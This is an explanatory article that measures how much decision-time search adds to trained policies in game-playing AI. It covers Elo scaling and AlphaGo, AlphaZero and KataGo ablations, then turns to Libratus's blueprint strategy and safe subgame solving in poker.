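# How much search at decision time adds to a fixed policy: evidence from game-playing AI

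## Policies, search and how playing strength is measured

A game-playing program can choose a move directly from what it learned in training, or it can first look ahead, using computation to examine the positions that might follow each available move. Most of the strongest programs for chess, Go and poker combine the two, which makes it hard to tell how much of their strength comes from looking ahead. Researchers have measured the difference in several games by running a program with its lookahead switched off. Their results also matter for AI systems outside games, because a large gain from looking ahead would mean that a trained system could become much more capable through extra computation alone.

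Chess programs have used lookahead from the start. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing AI, traces their standard design to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. The design combines a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that gives each position a numerical score. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. In 2006 researchers introduced a method that samples lines of play instead of trying every move, and it did much better in Go. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, combined that method with neural networks and beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Once a network could pick good moves without search, it made sense to ask what search added.

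### Two ways of choosing a move

A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation directly to a move, or to probabilities over moves. It is usually a trained neural network, sometimes a stored table. A *value estimate* is a prediction of the final outcome from a given position. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go only from games against itself, gets both from one network. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). To play on the policy alone, the program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability.

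Looking ahead also requires a *simulator*, an exact or learned model that gives the position resulting from a move. The rules of chess and Go serve as exact simulators. *Inference-time search* means using computation to examine possible futures when making a decision, without changing the network's weights (the numbers set during training).

The two can disagree, as in this small example. A player must choose between capturing a pawn and making a quiet defensive move, and the opponent has two replies to each. The invented values below are the player's expected score, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

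| Move | Policy probability | Value right after the move | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 (opponent recaptures) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The policy puts 70% on the capture, perhaps because captures of this kind usually turned out well in training. One step of lookahead also favors the capture, which scores 0.75 against 0.55 for the quiet move. The second step adds the opponent's reply, and the opponent will pick the one that is worst for the first player. The capture is then worth 0.20 and the quiet move 0.50, so the player should make the quiet move. The *minimax* rule is to assume the worst at the opponent's turns and choose the best at one's own. The program's weights did not change between the two choices. It applied the same value estimate to later positions,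 where the recapture had already happened and the damage was easier to detect.

Search helps only if the later estimates are better than the early ones. If the 0.20 were an error and the true value were 0.70, search would have led the program to drop a good move. Too little search can also weaken play. In *Efficient Thinking*, an independent developer's study of a small chess network, Alsakka (2026) found that searching one move ahead lowered the rating by 34 points, while searching two moves ahead raised it by 103. Alsakka's explanation, also given in the table, is that a one-move search commits to a capture without reaching the recapture. This is plausible, but the 34-point loss is well within the experiment's typical error of about 100 points.

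Trying every line soon becomes impossible. With 30 possible moves in each position, a fairly ordinary number in chess, two steps lead to 900 final positions and six steps to 729 million. Programs therefore skip most lines. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method from 2006, grows a tree of positions through repeated simulations, favouring moves that look good or that it has explored little. A good network lets it skip many lines. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

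A program can also use *training-time search*, in which it searches for better moves than its network would choose and the network learns to imitate them. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations for each move of its practice games, and each update brought the network's move probabilities closer to those the search produced. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly distinguishes, for AI models in general, between extra computation used to serve a request and extra computation used to produce training data.

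### Hidden information and equilibrium

In a game of *perfect information*, such as chess, both players see the whole position, while in a game of *imperfect information* something is hidden. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents, gives the example of private cards in poker. When information is hidden, opponents can exploit predictable play. A poker player who bets only with strong hands lets observant opponents know when to fold, so a good player must sometimes bluff, and do so at random.

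The standard idea of good play in such games is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign at random with equal probability. Equilibrium is especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one algorithm for games with and without hidden information, describes equilibrium play in these games as a perfect defence because it will not lose on average against any opponent and can profit when the opponent makes mistakes. It does not profit from every mistake, though. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

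*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is how much worse the strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its strongest possible opponent. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) defines it as

exploitability(σ) = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ)),

where u is the player's average payoff, σ\* is an equilibrium strategy and BR(σ) is the best response to σ. Take a player who chooses rock half the time and the other signs a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the exploitability is 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Always playing paper is the best response to it, but that strategy loses every round to scissors. *StratFormer* gives the general warning that a best response can itself become highly exploitable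 if the player has misjudged the opponent.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the strongest possible opponent, which is practical mainly in small games. Researchers often use Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games, and *Student of Games* describes the equilibrium guarantee as less meaningful outside them. In larger games, researchers often have to rely on results against particular opponents.

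Lookahead is harder when information is hidden. A chess position can be evaluated on its own, but the value of a poker situation depends on which hands each player would have played to reach it. Poker programs therefore use *subgame solving*, which computes a more detailed strategy during play for the part of the game that the players have reached.

### What an Elo point means

For chess and Go, researchers mostly report strength as an *Elo rating*. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for human players. The difference d between two ratings predicts the higher-rated player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half:

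expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating difference of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. A difference of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's expected score. At 2,000 points the expected score is 0.99999, and the weaker player can expect about one win in 100,000 games.

AlphaGo Zero with search rated more than 2,000 points above its own network without search. Nobody plays 100,000 games to check a gap that large. The estimate comes from a tournament that included several other programs rated between the two, and it assumes that the odds multiply. If A scores ten points for each one of B's, and B scores ten for each one of C's, then A should score a hundred for each one of C's.

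Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that real games need not obey this rule. It fails where players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but it can also fail without a circle. Suppose player 1 scores 55% against each of two rivals, and player 2 scores 95% against player 3. Player 1 is the favourite in every match it plays. Yet over one game against each rival, player 2 would average 1.40 points and player 1 only 1.10, so Elo ranks player 2 first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) finds that Elo's prediction errors can also grow quickly when the pool of opponents contains near-copies of one player. This is a concern wherever a program's rivals are mostly its own earlier versions.

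Ratings do not carry over from one game to another, even where they work well within a single game, and luck is the simplest reason. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all rounds of a game and skill decides the rest. A perfect player then beats a hopeless one 75% of the time, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 191 points. In that game, 100 points is more than half of the distance from hopeless to perfect.

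*Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck, discusses a related way to compare games, which is to count the players in the longest possible line where each beats the next at least 60% of the time. It gives 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. A 60% score corresponds to about 70 Elo points, so the longest chess line spans roughly 1,000 points and the longest Yahtzee line about 140. The chess figure is probably too low, since the ratings of human players differ by more than 2,000 points, but the contrast between the games is clear. Poker is closer to Yahtzee than to chess. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports a study that used the spread of ratings to separate skill from chance and placed poker below the point at which skill counts as much as chance.

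Elo can also miss differences in exploitability when a player deliberately randomises. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player scores 50% against a player who always chooses rock, so a match between them shows no Elo difference, although the equilibrium player has an exploitability of 0 and the other player has an exploitability of 1. Draws affect the scale as well. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go. A gain of 100 points near the top of chess may therefore represent a larger improvement than 100 points in Go.

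### Measuring what search adds

The cleanest test compares the same weights with and without search, against the same opponents. Alsakka ran such a test on a chess network with 3.45 million parameters, playing it against Stockfish at several fixed strengths. The policy alone had a rating of 2,448, which rose to 2,734 with 800 MCTS simulations per move and 2,967 with 12,800. The time per move rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 14 seconds. These ratings are not comparable with human ones, because Stockfish had only a few hundredths of a second per move. The ratings with search have errors of 76 to 115 points, much smaller than the total gain of 519 points.

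Smaller rating differences are less reliable. Alsakka also tried a modified search that ran almost five times as fast as ordinary MCTS and seemed to match its strength, based on ratings with an error of 89 points. In thousands of direct games, the modified version was about 200 points weaker at an equal number of simulations.

Since Elo points differ between games, the gain from search can instead be expressed in units of training. The *training-equivalent factor* is how many times larger the model or its training would have to be to match that gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define a version of it, the "compute-equivalent gain", for any improvement that developers add after the initial training. One measures the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, with and without the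 improvement, and then estimates the computation C′ that a model without it would need to reach the improved level. The factor is C′/C. For example, if a network with search plays as well as one without search that had five times the training, the factor is 5.

Estimating C′ is the weak step, because often nobody has trained the larger model. Alsakka's figures show how much the estimate can then depend on extrapolation. Training on eight times more data added about 90 points. If every further eightfold increase added another 90, matching the 286 points from 800 simulations would take roughly 700 times the data, and matching the full 519 points would take about 160,000 times. If the measured increase had been 60 points, a difference well within the noise, the estimate of 700 times would rise to 20,000. No usable factor can be estimated for parameters, because networks up to twice the size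 showed no clear improvement.

Davidson and colleagues warn that in this last situation, where more training does not help, a very high factor may be a poor measure of how good the improvement is. They add that the factor can change with the size of the model. It can also differ if it is based on how much smaller a model with the improvement could be for the same performance. A factor of 5 on one task does not make search as useful overall as five times the training, because extra training tends to help with many tasks.

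Few published comparisons isolate the effect of search as cleanly as switching it on and off would. Programs often run on different hardware, so equal thinking time does not mean equal computation. In the tournament that rated AlphaGo Zero, every program had five seconds per move, but AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's TPU chips, the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48, and the earliest version ran on 176 graphics processors.

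The use of search in training is harder to correct for. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the results of search, so it keeps some of the benefit even when the program plays without search. The difference in strength with and without search therefore understates what search contributed to the whole system. It may also overstate what search would add to a network built to play alone, since DeepMind designed this one to guide a search.

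Developers also tend to change several things between one match and the next. DeepMind changed both the networks and the search between the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues tested the network changes while keeping the search the same. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Anyone who compared only the two finished programs' ratings could easily credit those points to search.

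## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with and without tree search

DeepMind measured how much search adds to its Go programs with AlphaGo in 2016 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Both programs use a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) that relies on neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to estimate how good each position is.

### How the tree search works

The search stores three numbers for each move a it has considered in a position s. P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have included the move, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the four steps of each simulation in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*.

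The simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree (*selection*). At every position it takes the move with the highest score, which is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b in that position and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves the policy network considers likely, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. At the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

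Eventually the walk reaches a position outside the tree. The search adds that position and runs the policy network on it once to get probabilities for the next moves (*expansion*). AlphaGo added a position only after about 40 visits, while AlphaGo Zero added each new position immediately.

In the next step, *evaluation*, AlphaGo scored the new position by averaging two estimates. One was the value network's prediction, and the other was the result of a *rollout*, in which a small, fast policy played both sides to the end of the game. The rollout policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network, but it predicted human experts' moves only 24% of the time, compared with 57%. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and used only its network's value estimate.

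Finally, the search adds one to N for every move along the path and updates each Q to the new average (*backup*). When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average because a few outliers can distort an average.

This example reuses the choice between capturing a pawn, which has a policy probability of 0.70, and making a quiet move, which has 0.30. Here c is 1, and values are on AlphaGo's scale, where −1 is a certain loss, 0 an even game and +1 a certain win. The capture looks worth 0.50 at first and −0.60 once the opponent recaptures. The quiet move looks worth 0.10 at first and 0.00 after the best reply. Three simulations go as follows.

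| Simulation | Score of the capture | Score of the quiet move | Path taken | Value found | Capture afterwards | Quiet move afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture (higher P breaks the tie) | 0.50 | N = 1, Q = 0.50 | N = 0, Q = 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 + 0.70 × 1/2 = 0.85 | 0 + 0.30 × 1/1 = 0.30 | Capture, then recapture | −0.60 | N = 2, Q = −0.05 | N = 0, Q = 0 |
| 3 | −0.05 + 0.70 × 1.41/3 = 0.28 | 0 + 0.30 × 1.41/1 = 0.42 | Quiet move | 0.10 | N = 2, Q = −0.05 | N = 1, Q = 0.10 |

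The second simulation reaches the recapture, so the third goes to the quiet move. After three simulations, the capture has two visits and the quiet move has one, so a program that stopped there would play the capture. The fourth simulation also goes to the quiet move, which scores 0.360 against 0.354 for the capture. If every later visit returns the value after the opponent's best reply, the quiet move leads by six visits to four after ten simulations.

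Minimax would have valued the capture at −0.60 as soon as it saw the recapture, whereas the average after two simulations is only −0.05. The average falls towards −0.60 as more simulations go through the strongest reply. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero preprint that this gradual averaging has an advantage. Neural networks occasionally make large errors, which tend to cancel out in an average over many positions, while minimax passes the largest error up to the root of the tree.

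### AlphaGo with parts removed

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions played on an online Go server. The researchers then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, the copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which Silver and colleagues call the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

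The network did use a little lookahead, because one of its inputs came from a small hand-written search for *ladders*, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero, which takes only the stones as input, learned ladders surprisingly late in training.

A tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts missing measured what each part contributed. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

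| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network used a much simpler set of move patterns to guide the search. The complete program rated 1,373 Elo points above the policy network playing alone. This gap probably overstates what search adds, because the network in the table is the original one, which imitates humans. A copy improved by reinforcement learning scored above 80% against the original, which is worth at least 240 Elo points, so the gap between the complete program and the improved copy would have been about 1,100 points or less. AlphaGo used the weaker network because the search worked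 better with it. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because human players choose from a wider range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

Search helped little without good guidance. The version with rollouts and no networks searched for five seconds per move but still rated below the policy network playing without search. The policy network won 78% of the games between them. Adding the policy network to the rollout version raised its rating by 959 points.

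Silver and colleagues also write that their networks, without lookahead, matched state-of-the-art search programs. This is true of Pachi but not of the commercial program Crazy Stone, which was rated 1,929. Even the human-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move, but it won only 8% against Crazy Stone.

A network that plays well on its own can be a bad choice for search. Without search, a wider policy network that averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against the standard network. Inside the search it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5 and the program could examine far fewer positions. Developers who build a program around search will therefore accept a weaker network if it is faster, which widens the gap between playing with and without search.

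More hardware raised AlphaGo's rating, with diminishing returns. At two seconds per move and 40 parallel search threads, its rating was 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two, 2,850 with four and 2,890 with eight. The first jump was probably so large because a single GPU could not keep up with 40 threads. A version spread over many machines reached 3,140 with 176 GPUs and 3,168 with 280. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points, less than a fifth of what the first five seconds of search had added to the policy network alone.

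### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

Silver and colleagues report ratings from a tournament in which DeepMind entered AlphaGo Zero's bare network as a separate player. The other players were AlphaGo Zero with search and three earlier versions: AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015; AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol; and AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

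| Player | Elo | Points above the player in the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 89 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong without search as the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0. With five seconds of search per move, it was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds at that speed would allow about 20,000 simulations per move.

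The gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 211,000 to 1, so by this estimate the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The paper's formula uses the exponential function instead of the usual power of ten, which would make the odds only about 205 to 1. This must be a notation error, because the paper also equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which only the power of ten gives.

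The odds are much less certain than the formula makes them look. They depend on every step between the two players, and at the largest step, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, the weaker side should win only about one game in 630. Games between such unequal players give a poor estimate of the rating gap. When an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, for example, the result implied a gap of at least about 600 points (with 95% confidence) but put no upper limit on it. The estimate for the top step, from Master to AlphaGo Zero, is more reliable. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a separate match with two hours per player, which corresponds to a gap of 363 points, close to the tournament's 327.

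Games against humans support only the lower part of the rating scale. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, a known bias when programs play mainly against related programs. The 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee come from games between programs. If the total gap were overstated by 400 points, the implied odds would fall to about 21,000 to 1.

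In the 2016 tournament, one rating clearly failed to predict a direct result. AlphaGo without its policy network, searching with the value network and rollouts, rated 560 points above the policy network alone. That difference predicts a 96% score in their direct games, but the searching version scored 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 67%). Its rating came from games against other opponents, such as Crazy Stone, which it beat 80% of the time. So the figure of one in 200,000 should not be taken literally, though even an error of several hundred points would leave a very large gain from search. The claim that search was worth a 100,000-fold larger model starts from the same rating gap as the one-in-200,000 figure.

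Both AlphaGo Zero players use the same weights, which search had already shaped in training. Each practice position supplied two targets: π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and z, the winner of the game. Training adjusted the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value estimate, p its move probabilities and θ its weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the last discourages large weights. The middle term is smallest when p equals π, which is how the network absorbs what the search has found. The 2,130 points are what search at play time adds on top of that.

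Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the 2016 version of AlphaGo gives a rough idea of how much a network can learn from search, since both papers use the same rating scale. AlphaGo Zero's network alone rated about 1,540 points above AlphaGo's policy network alone. It also rated above the full single-machine AlphaGo, which reached 2,890 with search. Imitating search was only part of the reason, because the new network also had about 80 layers instead of 13 and trained for 40 days.

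Search added 1,373 points in 2016 and 2,130 in 2017, even though the 2017 network had already learned from search. The two searches ran on different hardware and evaluated positions differently, so this does not prove that stronger networks gain more from search, but it makes it unlikely that little benefit was left after the network learned to imitate search. A network that never imitated a search would help to separate the effect of imitation from that of network strength. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents such a program, QZero, which learns Go by playing against itself with no search during training.

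### AlphaZero with more and less time

For chess and shogi, DeepMind varied the length of the search instead of switching it off. The AlphaZero preprint plots playing strength against thinking time for AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish and the shogi engine Elmo, and shows that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either conventional engine did. This surprised many specialists, who believed that minimax-based search was inherently better for these games.

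The final evaluation in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, provides firmer numbers. Stockfish and Elmo had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, while AlphaZero played with the same time or less. With a tenth of its opponent's time, AlphaZero still defeated Stockfish. In shogi, it won 91.2% of games against Elmo at equal time and 46% with a hundredth of the time. Leaving draws aside, those scores correspond to a lead of about 406 Elo points and a deficit of about 28. Cutting AlphaZero's time by a factor of 100 therefore lowered its performance by roughly 430 points, or 65 for each halving.

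A similar calculation for chess would show a much smaller difference, because frequent draws keep scores close to 50%. At equal time, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57%, or an advantage of only about 50 Elo points.

These matches provide little evidence about how AlphaZero plays without search. Even at a hundredth of the time, AlphaZero gained 0.15 seconds per move instead of 15, enough to search about 9,000 positions at its usual speed of 60,000 per second. That is a large search by human standards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster examines hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions.

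### Has any Go network become superhuman without search?

AlphaGo Zero's network played at roughly professional level without search in 2017. Go networks have improved since, and most of the public evidence about them comes from KataGo, an open-source program. Its creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that it extends the technology of AlphaZero and related systems.

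*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's strongest well-tested network of that year, playing without search, would be rated about 2,738 on the Go Ratings website, where the top human was rated 3,845. At that rating, the network would be a weak professional.

This estimate also links several comparisons, starting with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals while running 80,000 simulations per move. The researchers assumed that it would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, and judged an older KataGo network to be about as strong as ELF OpenGo's improved final version. They then estimated that cutting the older network's search from 80,000 simulations to 1,600 lowered its rating by 834 points. With 1,600 simulations, the older network lost only 27 of 3,200 games to the newer network playing without search,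 a difference of 823 points.

The last of these steps is a large direct measurement, but the starting point is uncertain. After twenty wins in twenty games, the true winning rate could still be as low as 83% at the usual confidence level, which would lower the whole chain by about 120 points. The result also depends on the reference opponent. When the same researchers rated a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move, their estimates ranged from the human top 300 to slightly superhuman across three reference opponents. For KataGo, they also had evidence from an online Go server, where a nearly identical network without search ranked about level with a top-100 European player. Both methods put KataGo without search well below the best humans.

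With 8 simulations per move, the 2022 network gained 325 points over its rating without search, enough to place it in the world's top 500. It became superhuman somewhere above 128 simulations, and at 512 its rating was 4,500, a gain of 1,762 points. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) implies a rating of about 5,120 for KataGo's base network at 4,096 simulations. The gain from no search to 4,096 simulations is then close to 2,400 points, similar to the 2,130 for AlphaGo Zero, which a different team built.

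The first three doublings, from 1 simulation to 8, added about 108 points each, the next six about 240 each, and the three after that about 210 each. With only a few simulations, the search mostly explores the move the network already prefers. In the worked example, three simulations were too few to change the decision.

The amount of search needed to surpass the best humans varies widely between networks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that one KataGo network, trained further to resist opponents that had learned to beat KataGo, was rated 3,951 with 64 simulations, above the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. A network of a different design, a vision transformer, was still just below the human record with 32,768 simulations and passed it with 65,536.

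KataGo has become considerably stronger since then. In July 2026 its developers released the first official version to support transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. Volunteers have now produced 5.4 billion training positions, up from the 2.9 billion used to train the 2022 network. But KataGo's published ratings are based on games with several hundred simulations per move, so they do not show how well the new networks play without search.

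In 2022, plots of rating against the number of simulations had nearly the same shape for weak and strong KataGo networks, with the whole curve higher for stronger networks. If this still holds, then as a rough guess, a network about 1,100 rating points stronger than the 2022 one at equal simulations would match the best humans with no search. Continued training could produce such a network, and one of the newest may already be strong enough. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, and every Go program known to be superhuman still uses search when it plays.

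## Two-player poker: Libratus

In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Like AlphaGo, Libratus combined a strategy computed in advance with search during play, though hidden cards make that search harder than in Go.

Each player in this game holds two private cards. Five shared cards follow in three stages, with three on the *flop*, one on the *turn* and one on the *river*. Players bet before the flop and again after each stage. "No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make before the deal. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a rival program, reports that folding every hand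 loses 750 mbb per hand and that professionals aim to win at least 50.

### Why one part of the game cannot be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a small zero-sum game, Coin Toss. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then either sells the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed Heads and losing $0.50 if it landed Tails, or plays on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

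Someone who saw only the guessing stage might guess each side half of the time, since the coin is fair and the two guesses pay the same. The best strategy is in fact to guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. Suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability q. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2q to player 1 after Heads and 2q − 1 after Tails. Player 1 will take the better of selling and playing on in each case, for an average of

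½ · max(0.50, 1 − 2q) + ½ · max(−0.50, 2q − 1) = |q − 0.25|.

Player 1 averages $0.75 if player 2 always guesses Heads, and $0.25 if player 2 always guesses Tails or guesses at random. The average falls to zero only if player 2 guesses Heads 25% of the time, because playing on is then worth as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed.

If the selling prices were swapped, so that Tails was the lucky side, player 2's best strategy would be to guess Heads 75% of the time. If selling were worth nothing either way, player 2 should guess each side half the time. The rules of the guessing stage are the same in all three cases. The best strategy still depends on what selling is worth, even though player 2 guesses only when player 1 has not sold. Similarly, the right reply to a large bet in poker depends on which hands the opponent would have folded or played differently earlier.

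### Abstraction and the blueprint strategy

The traditional approach was to solve the whole game in advance. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solved a much smaller version, called an *abstraction*. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes how Libratus's first module did this. The module allowed only certain bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. It also grouped similar hands into buckets and treated all hands in a bucket as identical. The 55 million possible hands on the turn went into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion on the river went into 1.25 million. It did not group hands in the first two betting rounds.

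Libratus then played simulated hands against itself to find a strategy for the abstraction, using Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision by one of the players, this method compares what each available action would have earned with the current strategy's average result, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its *regret*. In the most common version, the next simulation chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If betting has a regret of 300, calling 100 and folding −200, the program bets 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all simulations approaches a Nash equilibrium. Libratus also skipped most actions with very negative regret, which tripled the speed of the process.

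The result was the *blueprint strategy*, a table covering the whole abstraction. It is close to an equilibrium of the abstraction but may be far from an equilibrium of real poker. One reason is that opponents can bet amounts the abstraction does not contain, which the program then has to round.

Claudico, an earlier program by Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, shows how costly rounding can be. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives its formula. If the opponent bets a fraction x of the pot, and the nearest sizes in the abstraction are A and B, Claudico rounds to A with probability

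f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

For a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. If the nearest sizes are no bet (0) and a quarter of the pot (0.25), f(x) is 1/6, so Claudico would treat the bet as no bet one time in six. These errors could build up over a hand. In one hand against a professional, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in about half of its chips. It needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify calling, and it had about 33% against its opponent's hand. Because of rounding, it had looked up a strategy for a pot in which it had put in about 7,000 chips, when it had actually put in close to 10,000.

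### Unsafe and safe subgame solving

A program can correct such errors during play through subgame solving. The simplest form, *unsafe subgame solving*, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. From that assumption, the program calculates how likely each hidden hand is, then finds the best strategy for those probabilities.

Unsafe subgame solving can go badly wrong in Coin Toss. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 plays on three quarters of the time after Heads and half of the time after Tails. Heads is then 60% likely whenever player 1 plays on, so the unsafe solution is always to guess Heads. But player 1 can depart from the blueprint and average $0.75 by selling after Heads and playing on only after Tails. Player 2's blueprint was already poor. It guessed Heads half of the time, guessed Tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise conceded the dollar. Player 1 could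 average $0.50 against it, so solving the subgame raised player 2's exploitability by half.

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) presented safe subgame solving, the first method with a guarantee against this. At the start of the subgame, the method lets the opponent either enter or take a fixed payoff equal to what their hand could earn against the blueprint. The program then looks for a strategy against which no hand earns more by entering than by taking the payoff. The blueprint always meets this condition, so a solution exists, and the new strategy cannot be more exploitable than the blueprint.

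In the Coin Toss example, the fixed payoffs are $0 after Heads and $0.50 after Tails. Player 2 can meet both conditions by guessing Heads between 50% and 75% of the time. A refinement called Maxmargin picks the strategy with the largest improvement in the worst case, which here means guessing Heads 62.5% of the time. This lowers exploitability to $0.375, which is still far from optimal.

Brown and Sandholm's refinement, Reach, also accounts for what the opponent gave up earlier. If player 1 plays on after Heads, they have turned down $0.50 from selling. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing on after Heads rise from $0 to $0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to play on instead of selling. The range of acceptable strategies now extends down to guessing Heads 25% of the time, which is the best strategy.

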